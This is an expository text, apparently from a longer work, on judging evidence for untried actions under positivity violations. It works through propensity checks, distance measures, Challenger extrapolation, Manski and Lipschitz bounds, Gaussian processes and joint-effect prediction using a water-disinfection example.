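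### Propensities, effective sample size and subgroup searches

Once analysts have separated records of outcomes from other text, they can measure how well those records cover an action. The most common way is to train a classifier to estimate each unit's propensity, which is its probability of treatment given its circumstances.

In *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) turn this into an automatic check. They sort the probabilities into 100 bins and look for bins that contain treated units but no untreated ones, or the reverse. A statistical test screens out gaps that could be due to chance, and a decision tree describes the rest in readable rules. To test the method, they took data from a software company's email campaign and deleted the emailed customers whose profiles were 1,500 to 1,800 days old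 and whose last email was less than 50 days earlier, and the method found the resulting gap.

The check depends on how well the classifier estimates propensities. Logistic regression, a common choice, never returns exactly zero, so it gives a positive propensity even where nobody got the treatment. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* that an analyst who drops cases with extreme scores may not be able to tell which kinds of people the results no longer cover.

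Effective sample size reduces the inverse propensity weights to a single number:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose ten batches got ultraviolet light. Nine had a propensity of 0.5, so each has a weight of 2, and one batch from a muddy day had a propensity of 0.05, so its weight is 20. The weights sum to 38 and their squares sum to 436, so the effective sample size is 38²/436, or about 3.3. The ten batches give about as much information as three equally weighted ones, because one batch has more than half the total weight. If all ten had a weight of 2, the effective sample size would be 10.

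Hofstede shows that the effective sample size can fail completely when there is no overlap. If every muddy-day batch gets ultraviolet light and no clear-day batch does, each treated batch has a propensity of one and therefore a weight of 1. The effective sample size of ten treated batches is then 10²/10 = 10, the highest possible score. The formula uses only the treated batches, so it leaves out the clear days entirely.

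Hofstede also argues that the standard formula does not suit causal questions and proposes a "targeted" version, which compares the weighted estimate with what a randomized experiment would give. In simulations with 500 units, the targeted measure fell at first as the treated and untreated groups moved apart, as it should. But for one common estimator it then rose, and it equaled the full sample size once the groups had separated entirely. Hofstede considers this a minor weakness because such an extreme case would be obvious from the propensities, but it matters more for an approval rule based only on the final number.

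Tree searches look directly for subgroups with almost no treated or almost no untreated people. An algorithm called PoRT uses each person's characteristics and treatment to build many small decision trees, each of which divides the sample by one or two of those characteristics. By default, it flags any subgroup that contains at least 5% of the sample if fewer than 5% of its members got the treatment or fewer than 5% went without it. It lists the flagged subgroups in plain terms, such as "aged 75 or older".

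PoRT's developers used it to reanalyze four published medical studies, then excluded the flagged subgroups that made clinical sense and re-estimated the effects. A ratio above 1 means that the counted event, such as death, was more common with the treatment.

| Treatment studied | Patients | Subgroups flagged | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates after brain injury | 1,088 | 9 | Odds ratio 2.2 | Odds ratio 1.9 |
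| Kidneys from marginal donors | 4,833 | 1 | Hazard ratio 1.3 | Hazard ratio 1.3 |
| Machine storage of donor kidneys | 1,978 | 2 | Hazard ratio 0.9 | Hazard ratio 0.8 |
| Drugs to prevent rejection in elderly kidney recipients | 383 | 0 | No change | No change |

The original researchers had already reported two of the 12 subgroups. Of the ten new ones, seven were clinically plausible. In the barbiturate study, for instance, doctors rarely gave the drug to patients without raised pressure in the skull, because it is meant to lower that pressure. Excluding these patients and two other groups left 173 of the 1,088. In the study of machine storage, four hospitals had hardly used the machines before 2014, although France had introduced them in 2010, so the same action was nearly untried in some hospitals while others were using it. The revised estimate for that study also includes younger patients,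 whom the original researchers had excluded. The reanalysis changed none of the clinical conclusions, but it clarified which patients they applied to.

The reanalysis also exposed weaknesses in the method. Of the patients without raised pressure, 5.1% got barbiturates, just above the 5% threshold, so PoRT did not flag them as a group, only some combinations that included them. It also flagged three subgroups with no clinical explanation. Because PoRT only describes the sample, it cannot show whether a subgroup is empty by chance or because of a rule.

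Newer methods build on the same idea. Ter-Minassian and colleagues' trees estimate effects where there is enough overlap and give no estimate elsewhere, which explicitly signals to an approver that overlap is insufficient. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) covers studies of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, which need overlap for that variable as well as for the treatment.

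### Distance to the nearest record

All these measures require that someone in the data took the action. For the compound, a classifier has no examples to learn from, and the best estimate of the propensity is zero for every batch. The effective sample size is 0/0. A tree search flags the whole sample before making any splits. These results correctly show that the compound is untried, but they would be the same for chlorine at 3.0 mg/L, which seems much closer to what the utility knows.

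To tell these cases apart, an approver needs to measure how far a proposal is from the recorded actions. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes one test, by Gary King and Langche Zeng, that checks whether a new case falls inside the convex hull of the recorded cases, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Prediction counts as interpolation if the case is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside. When there are many variables, few cases pass this test.

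The hull can also contain actions that nobody has tried. On a plot of chlorine dose against ultraviolet lamp power, the utility's batches lie along the two axes, because no batch got both treatments. Their hull is a triangle with corners at no treatment, full chlorine and full ultraviolet light. Chlorine at 0.8 mg/L with the lamps at half power falls inside this triangle, so the test would give no warning if the two interact badly.

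Another approach is to compute the distance to the nearest recorded action. The inputs are a list of features, the proposal's value on each and the values for every recorded action. A common choice is Gower distance, which averages the differences over K features:

d = (1/K) · Σₖ |difference on feature k| / (range of feature k in the records)

For a yes-or-no feature, the term is 0 if the two actions match on that feature and 1 if they do not. The table gives the distance from each of the planner's proposals to its nearest record, first with two features and then with three.

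| Proposal | Chlorine dose and ultraviolet light | The same, plus "other chemical added" |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at 3.0 mg/L | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Chlorine at 2.0 mg/L with ultraviolet light | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| New compound | 0 | 0.33 |

With only two features, chlorine and ultraviolet light, the compound gets a distance of zero because it uses neither, just like untreated water. Adding a feature for other chemicals corrects this, but it also makes the higher chlorine dose look closer to the records, because the average now includes a feature on which that dose and the records don't differ.

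Listing more features does not solve the problem because, as Ter-Minassian and colleagues note, distance becomes problematic in high dimensions. Suppose actions have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. Two randomly chosen actions will differ on about 50% of them, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so the nearest record is barely closer than the farthest.

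Distances also need a scale. Hofstede describes a measure called effective data points, which approximates how many observations effectively contribute to an estimate and can handle continuous doses. The analyst must choose a kernel, a rule for how quickly a record's contribution shrinks with distance. A narrow kernel would give chlorine at 3.0 mg/L no support, while a wide one would count many of the batches treated at 2.0. Turning a distance into a forecast requires a further assumption about how smoothly outcomes change with the features. An approver could also check the predictor's stated confidence or whether several predictors disagree, but those are signals about the model and do not measure what the records cover.

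The choice of features can determine the forecast. Suppose the utility describes each treatment only by its oxidizing strength, a measure of how readily it attacks bacteria, and the compound matches chlorine at 2.0 mg/L. The compound's distance to the nearest record is again zero, but that record is now a chlorinated batch instead of an untreated one. A predictor that copied the nearest record would forecast a 6% failure rate using oxidizing strength, but 10% using chlorine dose and ultraviolet light. In both cases, the compound would be classified as not new. The right features are the ones that determine the compound's effect on the water, and the utility has no records of that effect.

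## Extrapolating by assuming smoothness, and computing bounds

Chlorine at 3.0 mg/L is easier to compare with the records than a new compound is, because it lies on the same scale as the recorded doses, 1.0 mg/L above the highest. A forecast can therefore start from how the failure rate changes with dose. In the utility's log, 10% of samples fail without chlorine, 9% at 0.5 mg/L, and 6% at 2.0 mg/L.

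### What fitted curves do beyond the data

These points lie on a straight line that falls by 2 percentage points per mg/L. Other curves fit them about as well but give different forecasts at higher doses.

| Curve fitted to the three doses | Forecast at 3.0 mg/L | Forecast at 6.0 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4% | −2% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 2% |
| Regression tree | 6% | 6% |
| Cubic curve | 8% | 64% |

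The line continues at the same slope and eventually predicts a negative failure rate. A logistic curve is a straight line in the log odds, so it flattens out as it approaches zero. A regression tree sorts the records into groups and predicts each group's average. Any dose above 2.0 falls into the top group, so the prediction stays at 6% however high the dose.

The cubic curve shows how much a flexible model's predictions outside the observed doses can depend on its exact form. The curve is 10 − 2a + 0.5·a(a − 0.5)(a − 2), where a is the dose. It passes through all three points and stays within 0.4 percentage points of the straight line up to 2.0 mg/L, but at 6.0 mg/L the two differ by 66 percentage points. More records at the same three doses, however many, could not distinguish the two curves. Records at doses in between could rule out this cubic, but not every curve that turns upward after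 2.0 mg/L.

The error bars that come with a fitted curve usually don't account for this problem. In simulations with two treatments, *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* tested a standard estimator that uses its fitted curve at every dose, including doses outside the data. When some of the doses could never occur in the data, the estimator's 95% intervals contained the true effect as little as 59% of the time, and this did not steadily improve with larger samples.

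### The Challenger launch

A well-known extrapolation of this kind concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after its launch on January 28, 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley describe the call in the introduction to a 1989 paper, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. The participants looked at a plot of the seven flights with heat damage to the O-rings and concluded that it showed no evidence of a temperature effect. The plot left out the flights without damage, because someone had thought them uninformative. Some participants wanted to wait until the temperature rose above 53°F, the lowest at any earlier launch, but the boosters' manufacturer recommended launching on schedule.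 After ignition, hot gas leaked through one of the joints.

With the missing flights included, damage is clearly more common at lower temperatures. But the 23 earlier flights all took place between 53°F and 81°F (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008, *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*). The launch temperature of 31°F was 22 degrees below that range, which is itself only 28 degrees wide.

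A committee on shuttle risk fitted a logistic curve to these flights in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). It offered the analysis only as an illustration of a method. At the leak-check pressure used on the later flights, the fitted curve for the chance that hot gas erodes a joint's main O-ring is

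log odds of erosion = 8.3 − 0.17 × (temperature in °F)

This gives a probability of 0.33 at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F, with a 90% interval at 31°F of about 0.5 to 1. The interval covers uncertainty in the coefficients but not in the logistic shape. A curve that matched this one down to 53°F and stayed flat below that would fit all 23 flights equally well, but it would give 0.33 at 31°F, which is outside the interval.

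Erosion destroys a shuttle only if gas also gets past the eroded ring and the backup ring then fails. No backup ring had failed on the earlier flights, so the committee left the chance that an eroded backup ring would fail as an unknown. If that chance was 0.25, the 90% interval for the probability of at least one of the six joints failing ran from 1.0% to 11.8%. The committee added that uncertainty about the 0.25 would make the interval much wider. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more at 60°F. Both analyses use the same 23 flights, so their results differ because of modeling choices.

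Later statisticians concluded that the choice of curve must be based on something other than the flight data. In *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, Fygenson (2008) writes that uncertainty about the model beyond the data range "cannot be data driven" and offers a family of curves ordered from optimistic to pessimistic. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz reject logistic regression for forecasts outside the sampled range. Their model gives a probability of damage for each of several assumed strengths of the temperature effect, and experts judge which strength is plausible.

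### Worst-case bounds

Instead of choosing one curve, an analyst can report every answer that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this type in 1990 that assume only that the outcome has a lowest possible value ℓ and a highest possible value u. The analyst splits the average outcome into a part from circumstances where the data support the action and a part from circumstances where they don't. If a share s of cases is unsupported, the bounds are

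supported part + s·ℓ ≤ E[Y(a)] ≤ supported part + s·u

In Labrecque's hospital example, the death rate with Program A was 2.3 per 1,000 births in three quarters of hospitals and unknown in the other quarter. The hospitals with known rates contribute 0.75 × 2.3, or about 1.7 deaths per 1,000 births, to the overall rate. The unknown rate could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the remaining hospitals add between 0 and 250. If every hospital used the program, mortality would therefore be between 1.7 and 251.7 per 1,000. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the hospitals with missing rates.

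The width of the bounds is s × (u − ℓ). For an untried action, s is 1, so the bounds cover the whole range of the outcome. For both chlorine at 3.0 mg/L and the new compound, they run from 0% to 100%.

### Limiting how fast the outcome can change

A smoothness assumption can narrow these bounds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) considers an organization that has data from one policy for choosing actions and wants to predict how another would perform. The new policy may take some actions in circumstances where the old one never did.

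Suppose the utility had used ultraviolet light only on clear water and now wanted to use it on every batch. As with Manski's bounds, we first split the overall failure rate into a supported part and an unsupported part. Say 80% of batches are clear, and 4% of these fail under ultraviolet light. The supported part is then 0.8 × 4%, or 3.2%. The unsupported part comes from the muddy 20%.

Next comes the assumption. Write μ(x) for the average outcome of the action in circumstances x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two sets of circumstances. Khan and colleagues assume that μ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

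|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′

The analyst then fits a curve μ̂ to the supported cases and finds the lowest average outcome that the unsupported cases could have by solving a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are the average outcomes at each case's circumstances. Supported cases must take their fitted values, and the average outcomes for any two cases may differ by at most L times the distance between the cases. A second linear program finds the highest average.

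Linear programs usually need a numerical solver, but these have an explicit solution. For each unsupported x, the limits are

lowest μ(x) = largest value of μ̂(x′) − L · d(x, x′) over supported x′

highest μ(x) = smallest value of μ̂(x′) + L · d(x, x′) over supported x′

The formula works because unsupported cases do not tighten each other's bounds. The distance from a supported case to x through another unsupported case is at least as long as the direct distance, so the resulting bound is never tighter. If the outcome has a known range, the analyst also truncates the bounds to that range.

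Turbidity measures how muddy the water is. To finish the example, suppose that all the muddy batches have a turbidity of 14, and that the utility has used ultraviolet light only up to a turbidity of 10, where 8% of batches fail. If L is 1 percentage point per unit of turbidity, the failure rate for muddy batches under ultraviolet light is between 4% and 12%. The overall rate is then between 3.2% + 0.2 × 4% = 4.0% and 3.2% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%. Manski's bounds would be 3.2% and 23.2%.

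Khan and colleagues prove that with enough data these limits converge to the tightest that the assumption allows, which even perfect knowledge of the supported region would not narrow. Convergence is slow when there are many covariates. With k covariates and n records, the mean squared error of the estimated limits shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(k+2)), so with eight covariates a thousand times as much data cuts it only by a factor of about four.

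### Two tests on altered real data

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two real data sets after removing overlap themselves, so they could compare the bounds with the true value. The first contains 1,299 records of yeast proteins in four classes, each described by eight measurements scaled from 0 to 1. An action is a guess at the class, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The new policy guesses at random, using probabilities from a fitted model. The old policy is the same except that it never makes guesses that the new policy makes with a probability below 5%. The table gives the share of 10,000 runs in which the interval came within 0.01 of containing the new policy's true success rate.

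| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No limit (Manski) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The collapse at L = 1 and L = 2 occurred because the data refuted the assumption. In larger samples, the fitted curve changed faster than L allows between supported cases, so the constraints contradicted each other and the program had no solution. The good results at L = 5 are less impressive than they look, because that assumption is weak. It allows two proteins that differ by 0.2 on a single measurement to have any outcomes at all.

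The second test, which is closer to a real decision, uses 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose a featured article at random for each visitor and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The researchers kept only the visits that fit a more selective policy, under which visitors scoring 0.5 or less on one trait saw only the articles expected to do well. They then estimated the click rate under lower cutoffs, which would show some of these visitors articles they never saw in the remaining data.

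As the cutoff rose from 0.25 to 0.4, the share of visits without overlap fell from 16.8% to 4.3%. A fitted model alone overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski's, and they widened where the model's error grew. For the larger values of L, the bounds always overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the full randomized data. These results are encouraging, but overlap held for most visits, and where it failed, the site had still shown the article to other visitors. An untried action has been shown to no one, so overlap fails for every visit.

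### Bounds for a higher dose

Both tests measure distance between circumstances. The formula relies on supported circumstances in which someone took the action, and an untried action has none. The limits are then the same as Manski's.

When the action is a dose, distance can be measured between doses instead. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes a 2018 method by Kim and colleagues that limits how fast the average outcome can change with the treatment level and derives explicit bounds from that limit. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* measures distance over treatments and circumstances together. The paper applies this to data on 259 women in California's Salinas Valley who were exposed to seven classes of pesticide. Exposures to five of the classes rise and fall together, so lowering one while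 holding the rest fixed creates mixtures that are rare or absent in the data. The bounds and a standard analysis led to different conclusions about whether one such change affects the risk of high blood pressure.

For the utility, suppose the failure rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per mg/L of chlorine. The nearest record is a failure rate of 6% at 2.0 mg/L. At 3.0 mg/L, 1.0 mg/L away, the failure rate lies between 6 − 5 = 1% and 6 + 5 = 11%. At 6.0 mg/L, 4.0 mg/L away, the same calculation gives −14% and 26%, but a rate can't be negative, so the range is 0% to 26%. The records at 0 and 0.5 mg/L are farther away and give looser limits.

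| Assumed L (percentage points per mg/L) | Range at 3.0 mg/L | Range at 6.0 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% to 8% | 0% to 14% |
| 5 | 1% to 11% | 0% to 26% |
| 10 | 0% to 16% | 0% to 46% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The 6% is an estimate. If it comes from 4,000 batches, sampling error adds about 0.7 percentage points at each end. More batches at 2.0 mg/L would reduce that error but would not change the ranges in the table.

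No value of L can show that 3.0 mg/L works better than 2.0. The range always extends as far above 6% as L allows, so it includes the possibility that the higher dose is worse. To rule that out, the utility would have to assume something about direction, such as that more chlorine never raises the failure rate. Khan and colleagues' framework also covers such assumptions. Combining this one with L = 5 would give a range of 1% to 6%, but the assumption could easily be false if the safety test also checks for harmful by-products of chlorine.

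The distance between the new compound and 2.0 mg/L of chlorine can't be measured in milligrams per liter, so the utility can't multiply it by L to get a bound. The compound's range therefore remains 0% to 100%. The utility could compare the two chemicals on a scale based on other features, but the bound would then depend on which features it chose.

### Gaussian processes

Lipschitz bounds treat every value inside the range alike. A Gaussian process gives a forecast and a variance instead. It is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the values at nearby points are strongly correlated and those at distant points hardly at all. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, use one to estimate treatment effects where some kinds of patients are missing from one of the treatment groups. The covariance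 between two points at distance d is

η² · exp(−½ (d/l)²)

where η sets how far the curve tends to stray from its prior average, and l, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades. With one record at distance d and noise variance σ², the variance of the forecast is

η² · [1 − η²/(σ² + η²) · exp(−(d/l)²)]

Close to the record the variance is about σ². It grows with distance and levels off at η², the variance the model started with.

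Suppose the utility sets η at 5 percentage points and l at 2 mg/L, and treats the 6% at 2.0 mg/L as one record with σ = 0.4. The standard deviation of the forecast is 0.4 percentage points at 2.0 mg/L, 2.4 at 3.0 mg/L, and 5.0 at 6.0 mg/L and above. An approver who saw these numbers would at least know that less evidence supports the forecast at 3.0 mg/L than the one at 2.0 mg/L.

But these numbers depend on the choice of η and l, much as the Lipschitz bounds depend on L. With l = 0.5 the standard deviation at 3.0 mg/L would be 5.0, and with l = 8 it would be 0.7. Zhu and colleagues let the data influence η and l, which helps only if the curve is as smooth outside the range of the data as inside it. The prior, which is also an assumption, caps the standard deviation, so it would be hardly larger at 60 mg/L than at 6.0. Lipschitz bounds with L = 5 would already have widened to 0% to 100%.

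Zhu and colleagues designed their method for practical violations of overlap, in which the missing patients resemble those in the data, but an untried dose is closer to a structural violation.

### Whether anyone can know L

The data can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough. Between 0 and 2.0 mg/L, the utility's failure rate falls by 2 percentage points per mg/L, so L must be at least 2. There are no records above 2.0 mg/L, where the outcome may change much faster, as Khan and colleagues warn. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* calls the adequacy of any given L "generally unverifiable". One way to choose L is to assume that the curve behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside, as *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) does. Applied to slopes, this would set L at 2 and give a range of 4% to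 8% at 3.0 mg/L. The rule is clear, but it is still an assumption about untried doses.

Thresholds are the main danger. Suppose chlorine starts to corrode the pipes above 2.5 mg/L, and the failure rate jumps to 60%. The records up to 2.0 mg/L would look the same, but the range of 1% to 11% at 3.0 mg/L would be badly wrong. For the range to include 60%, L would have to be 54, which is 27 times the slope in the records.

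Smaller mistakes in L may do little harm. In the simulations with two treatments, the researchers knew how large L needed to be. Intervals based on half that value contained the true effect 97% of the time, and those based on a quarter of it contained it 93% of the time. The intervals also performed well in a design where the slope had no upper limit, perhaps because nearly all the doses in question fell in a region where the slope was moderate. A threshold just above the highest recorded dose would be a much larger error than any of these.

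Defenders of the method reply that an analyst need not choose a single L. Khan and colleagues recommend starting with the conclusion that matters and working out how much smoothness it requires. For example, in the Yahoo data, the policy with a cutoff of 0.3 has a click rate of at least 4.5% if L is at most 0.5. Similarly, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, raise L until a finding no longer holds, then compare that value with the smoothness they see where data exist.

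The utility could ask whether a higher dose is no worse than leaving the water untreated, when 10% of samples fail. At 3.0 mg/L the upper limit on the failure rate is 6 + L percent, so the answer is yes if L is at most 4, twice the slope in the records. At 6.0 mg/L the upper limit is 6 + 4L percent, so L would have to be at most 1. The slope in the records is already 2, so no smoothness assumption that fits them can show that 6.0 mg/L is no worse than leaving the water untreated.

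This is more useful to an approver than a single forecast of 4% because it states the hidden assumption openly, so people can argue about it. The assumption may still be false. Comparing 4 with the recorded slope of 2 is reassuring only if chlorine acts much the same above 2.0 mg/L as below, and it would not if there were a threshold between 2.0 and 3.0 mg/L. Someone who knows what chlorine does to water and pipes would have to judge whether there is one.

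## Predicting new interventions from the effects of known ones

The planner's other two proposals change the kind of treatment instead of the dose. Predicting the effect of chlorine and ultraviolet light together requires a rule for combining their separate effects. Predicting the effect of the new compound requires a way to tell which recorded treatments it resembles.

### Adding or multiplying

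Without treatment 10% of samples fail, with chlorine 6% and with ultraviolet light 5%. One rule adds the reductions, which are 4 and 5 percentage points:

10% − 4% − 5% = 1%

Another multiplies the shares of failures that survive each treatment, which are 60% and 50%:

10% × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3%

Each rule matches a different pattern of failures. Suppose 10 of 100 batches would fail untreated, and a batch fails under both treatments together only if it would have failed under each alone. Chlorine alone prevents 4 of the 10 failures, and ultraviolet light alone prevents 5. If they prevent different failures, perhaps because they kill different microbes, 1 batch still fails, as the adding rule predicts. If light prevents the same share of failures whether or not chlorine would have prevented them, it prevents half of the 6 that chlorine leaves, and 3 batches fail, which is the multiplying rule's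 3%. If light prevents every failure that chlorine would have, 5 batches fail and adding chlorine makes no difference. The utility's records would be the same in all three cases because no batch got both treatments.

The treatments could also affect each other. Chlorine might weaken microbes that the light then kills, so that no batch fails, or the two might produce a harmful by-product that makes the pairing worse than no treatment. Statisticians call a departure from the expected combined effect an interaction, and whether there is one depends on the scale. A failure rate of 3% would mean no interaction on the multiplying scale but an interaction of 2 percentage points on the adding scale. If the utility would pay for both treatments only when at most 2% of samples fail, its decision depends on which scale it uses to predict the failure rate, and it can't tell which scale is right from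 records of each treatment used alone.

### A theorem about joint effects

*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) studies when experiments on one action at a time reveal the effect of setting several at once. It begins with a case in which this is impossible. In one model, an outcome occurs only if actions 1 and 2 are both on and a hidden cause is present. A second model drops the requirement that action 1 be on. Without intervention, action 1 is on exactly when the hidden cause is present, and action 2 is never on without action 1. The two models therefore produce the same data when nobody intervenes or when someone sets only one action. But if someone switches action 1 off and action 2 on, the outcome never occurs in the first model and occurs with probability p² in the second, where p is the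 probability of each of the two remaining causes.

To rule out such cases, the researchers assume that the outcome is a sum with one term per action:

Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + U

Each f can be any curve. C₁ and C₂ are hidden confounders, each of which affects one action and the outcome, and U is noise. Under this assumption and a condition on support, they prove that single-action experiments and ordinary records together identify the joint effect. For two actions, their decomposition gives

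E[Y | do(a₁), do(a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂]

Suppose a company advertises both by email and on social media. The first term on the right comes from an experiment that sets only the emails, using only the cases where social media spending happened to be a₂. The second term reverses the roles of email and social media, and the third comes from records collected without any experiment. The confounding that distorts each experiment also appears in the third term, so subtracting that term removes the confounding.

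All three terms are averages over cases in which both actions took the values in question. The condition on support guarantees that such cases exist by requiring the actions to cover the same values with and without intervention. Kekić and colleagues describe it as a version of positivity. Their theorem can therefore replace a missing joint experiment, but it still requires records of the combination, which the company has and the utility lacks.

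The utility can manage without them because its lottery removed confounding. Additivity alone then gives

E[Y(both)] = E[Y(chlorine)] + E[Y(light)] − E[Y(none)] = 6% + 5% − 10% = 1%

This is the adding rule again, and its accuracy depends on the same assumption. That assumption can't hold in general for failure rates, because they can't be negative. If light alone had cut failures to 3%, the same sum would give a rate of −1%.

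Kekić and colleagues note that many drug combinations have roughly additive effects when no specific mechanism links the drugs. They also cite ecological research in which threats to species reinforced each other, so additive models systematically underestimated extinction risk. As a compromise, they propose jointly testing the actions that may interact and assuming additivity only between groups. For example, if a utility were weighing five changes and only chlorine and light seemed likely to affect each other, it could test those two together and add the effects of the other three to their joint effect.

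In simulations with five actions, the method came close to the accuracy of a model trained directly on joint experiments, but it needed more than ten times as much data to reach a similar error.

### How well adding works for pairs of genes

Biologists have tested rules of this kind on a large scale. They use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to silence or activate a chosen gene, then measure the expression (activity) of thousands of genes in each cell. To test a predictor, they train it on some of these alterations and compare its predictions for the others with the measured results.

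*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models on data from an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. Five of the models were foundation models, which had already learned from large collections of cell data. The models trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

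The baseline for comparison was the sum of the two single-gene changes. Expression was recorded as logarithms, so adding the changes is the same as multiplying them on the original scale. If one activation doubles a gene's expression and another triples it, the baseline forecast for the pair is a sixfold increase, whereas adding the raw changes would give a fourfold one. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, measured over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

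The sum probably did well because interactions were rare. Of 124,000 combinations of an activated pair and a measured gene, 5,035 (about 4%) differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. An approver would care most about these interactions, but the sum cannot predict any of them because it only adds the separate effects. None of the deep models detected interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. They rarely predicted that two activations would reinforce each other, and they were seldom right when they did.

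A newer model does slightly better than the sum. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, trained a fairly simple neural network on single activations from the same experiment. To predict the effect of a pair, the network predicts the effect of one gene, applies the other gene to the result, and averages over both orders. On 111 held-out pairs, its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.853 with the measured changes, against 0.833 for the sum, and its average error was 16% lower. Its advantage over the sum was larger on the 36 least additive pairs than on the 36 most additive, which suggests that it had learned something about interactions. The sum was still better at matching each pair to its own response.

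Larger reported gains can reflect comparison with weaker baselines. In *Beyond Independent Genes*, Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.850 for their model on held-out pairs from this experiment, against 0.621 and 0.693 for two linear models. They do not report a result for the sum of single effects, which scored 0.833 in Bendidi and colleagues' test. The two studies split and scored the data differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the gain might disappear against this stronger baseline.

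### Placing a new intervention among known ones

The new compound has no recorded effect to add or multiply, so we need another way to predict its effect. We can describe every treatment by a set of features, learn how those features relate to outcomes, and apply that relationship to the new compound's features. A learned description like this is called a representation.

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, prove that a representation can support forecasts for untried values of a numerical action, such as a dose. They assume that the action changes some hidden features Z, which in turn determine the outcome:

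Z = M·A + V

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

M is a fixed matrix, ℓ can be almost any curve, and V and U are influences that the action does not affect. As with the curves fitted to chlorine doses, data on actions and outcomes alone do not settle the effect at untried values, but the hidden features provide the missing information. For an untried action a*, the average outcome is

E[Y | do(a*)] = E[ℓ(M·a* + V)]

One can compute this if the records show what ℓ is at the values of Z that a* would produce. Suppose disinfection depends on the water's oxidation level, and each mg/L of chlorine raises that level by 1 unit. Natural variation, V, adds a shift that is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 unit. Levels run from 1 to 3 at 2.0 mg/L, and would run from 2 to 4 at the untried dose of 3.0 mg/L. Half of the batches at 3.0 mg/L would then have levels between 2 and 3, which the utility has seen at 2.0 mg/L.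 It has no records for levels between 3 and 4. The theorem closes this gap by assuming that V can take any value, so every level sometimes occurs at every dose. Real variation has limits, and very high levels would be rare even where they were possible.

Natural variation can also be misleading because, for example, warm weather might raise both the oxidation level and the number of microbes. The method therefore calculates V = Z − M·A for each batch and adjusts for it.

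Often nobody has measured the right features. For these cases, Saengkyongam and colleagues train a neural network to recover the features from other measurements, such as sensor readings, while requiring the recovered features to respond linearly to the action. They prove that this finds the true features up to a linear change of coordinates, which is enough for the forecast. They assume that different values of the hidden features never produce the same readings, and that the action has at least as many independent components as there are hidden features. They tested the method on synthetic data.

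The crucial assumption is that the action keeps shifting the features at the same rate outside the recorded range. If it does, the result covers the pairing as well as the higher dose, because M·A adds the two treatments' shifts while ℓ can still be nonlinear. The treatments' effects on the hidden features then have to be additive, but their effects on the failure rate don't. The result doesn't cover the compound, because M has columns only for the recorded treatments.

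Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, develop a framework that can include such cases, because it starts from a description of the intervention, which they call an attribute. The attribute selects a setting, the setting determines how likely each hidden state (or "concept") is, and the hidden state produces the measurements. For the utility, the attribute could be a treatment's chemical description and the hidden state the condition of the water. The central quantity compares a treatment a with a reference a₀, such as no treatment:

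log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

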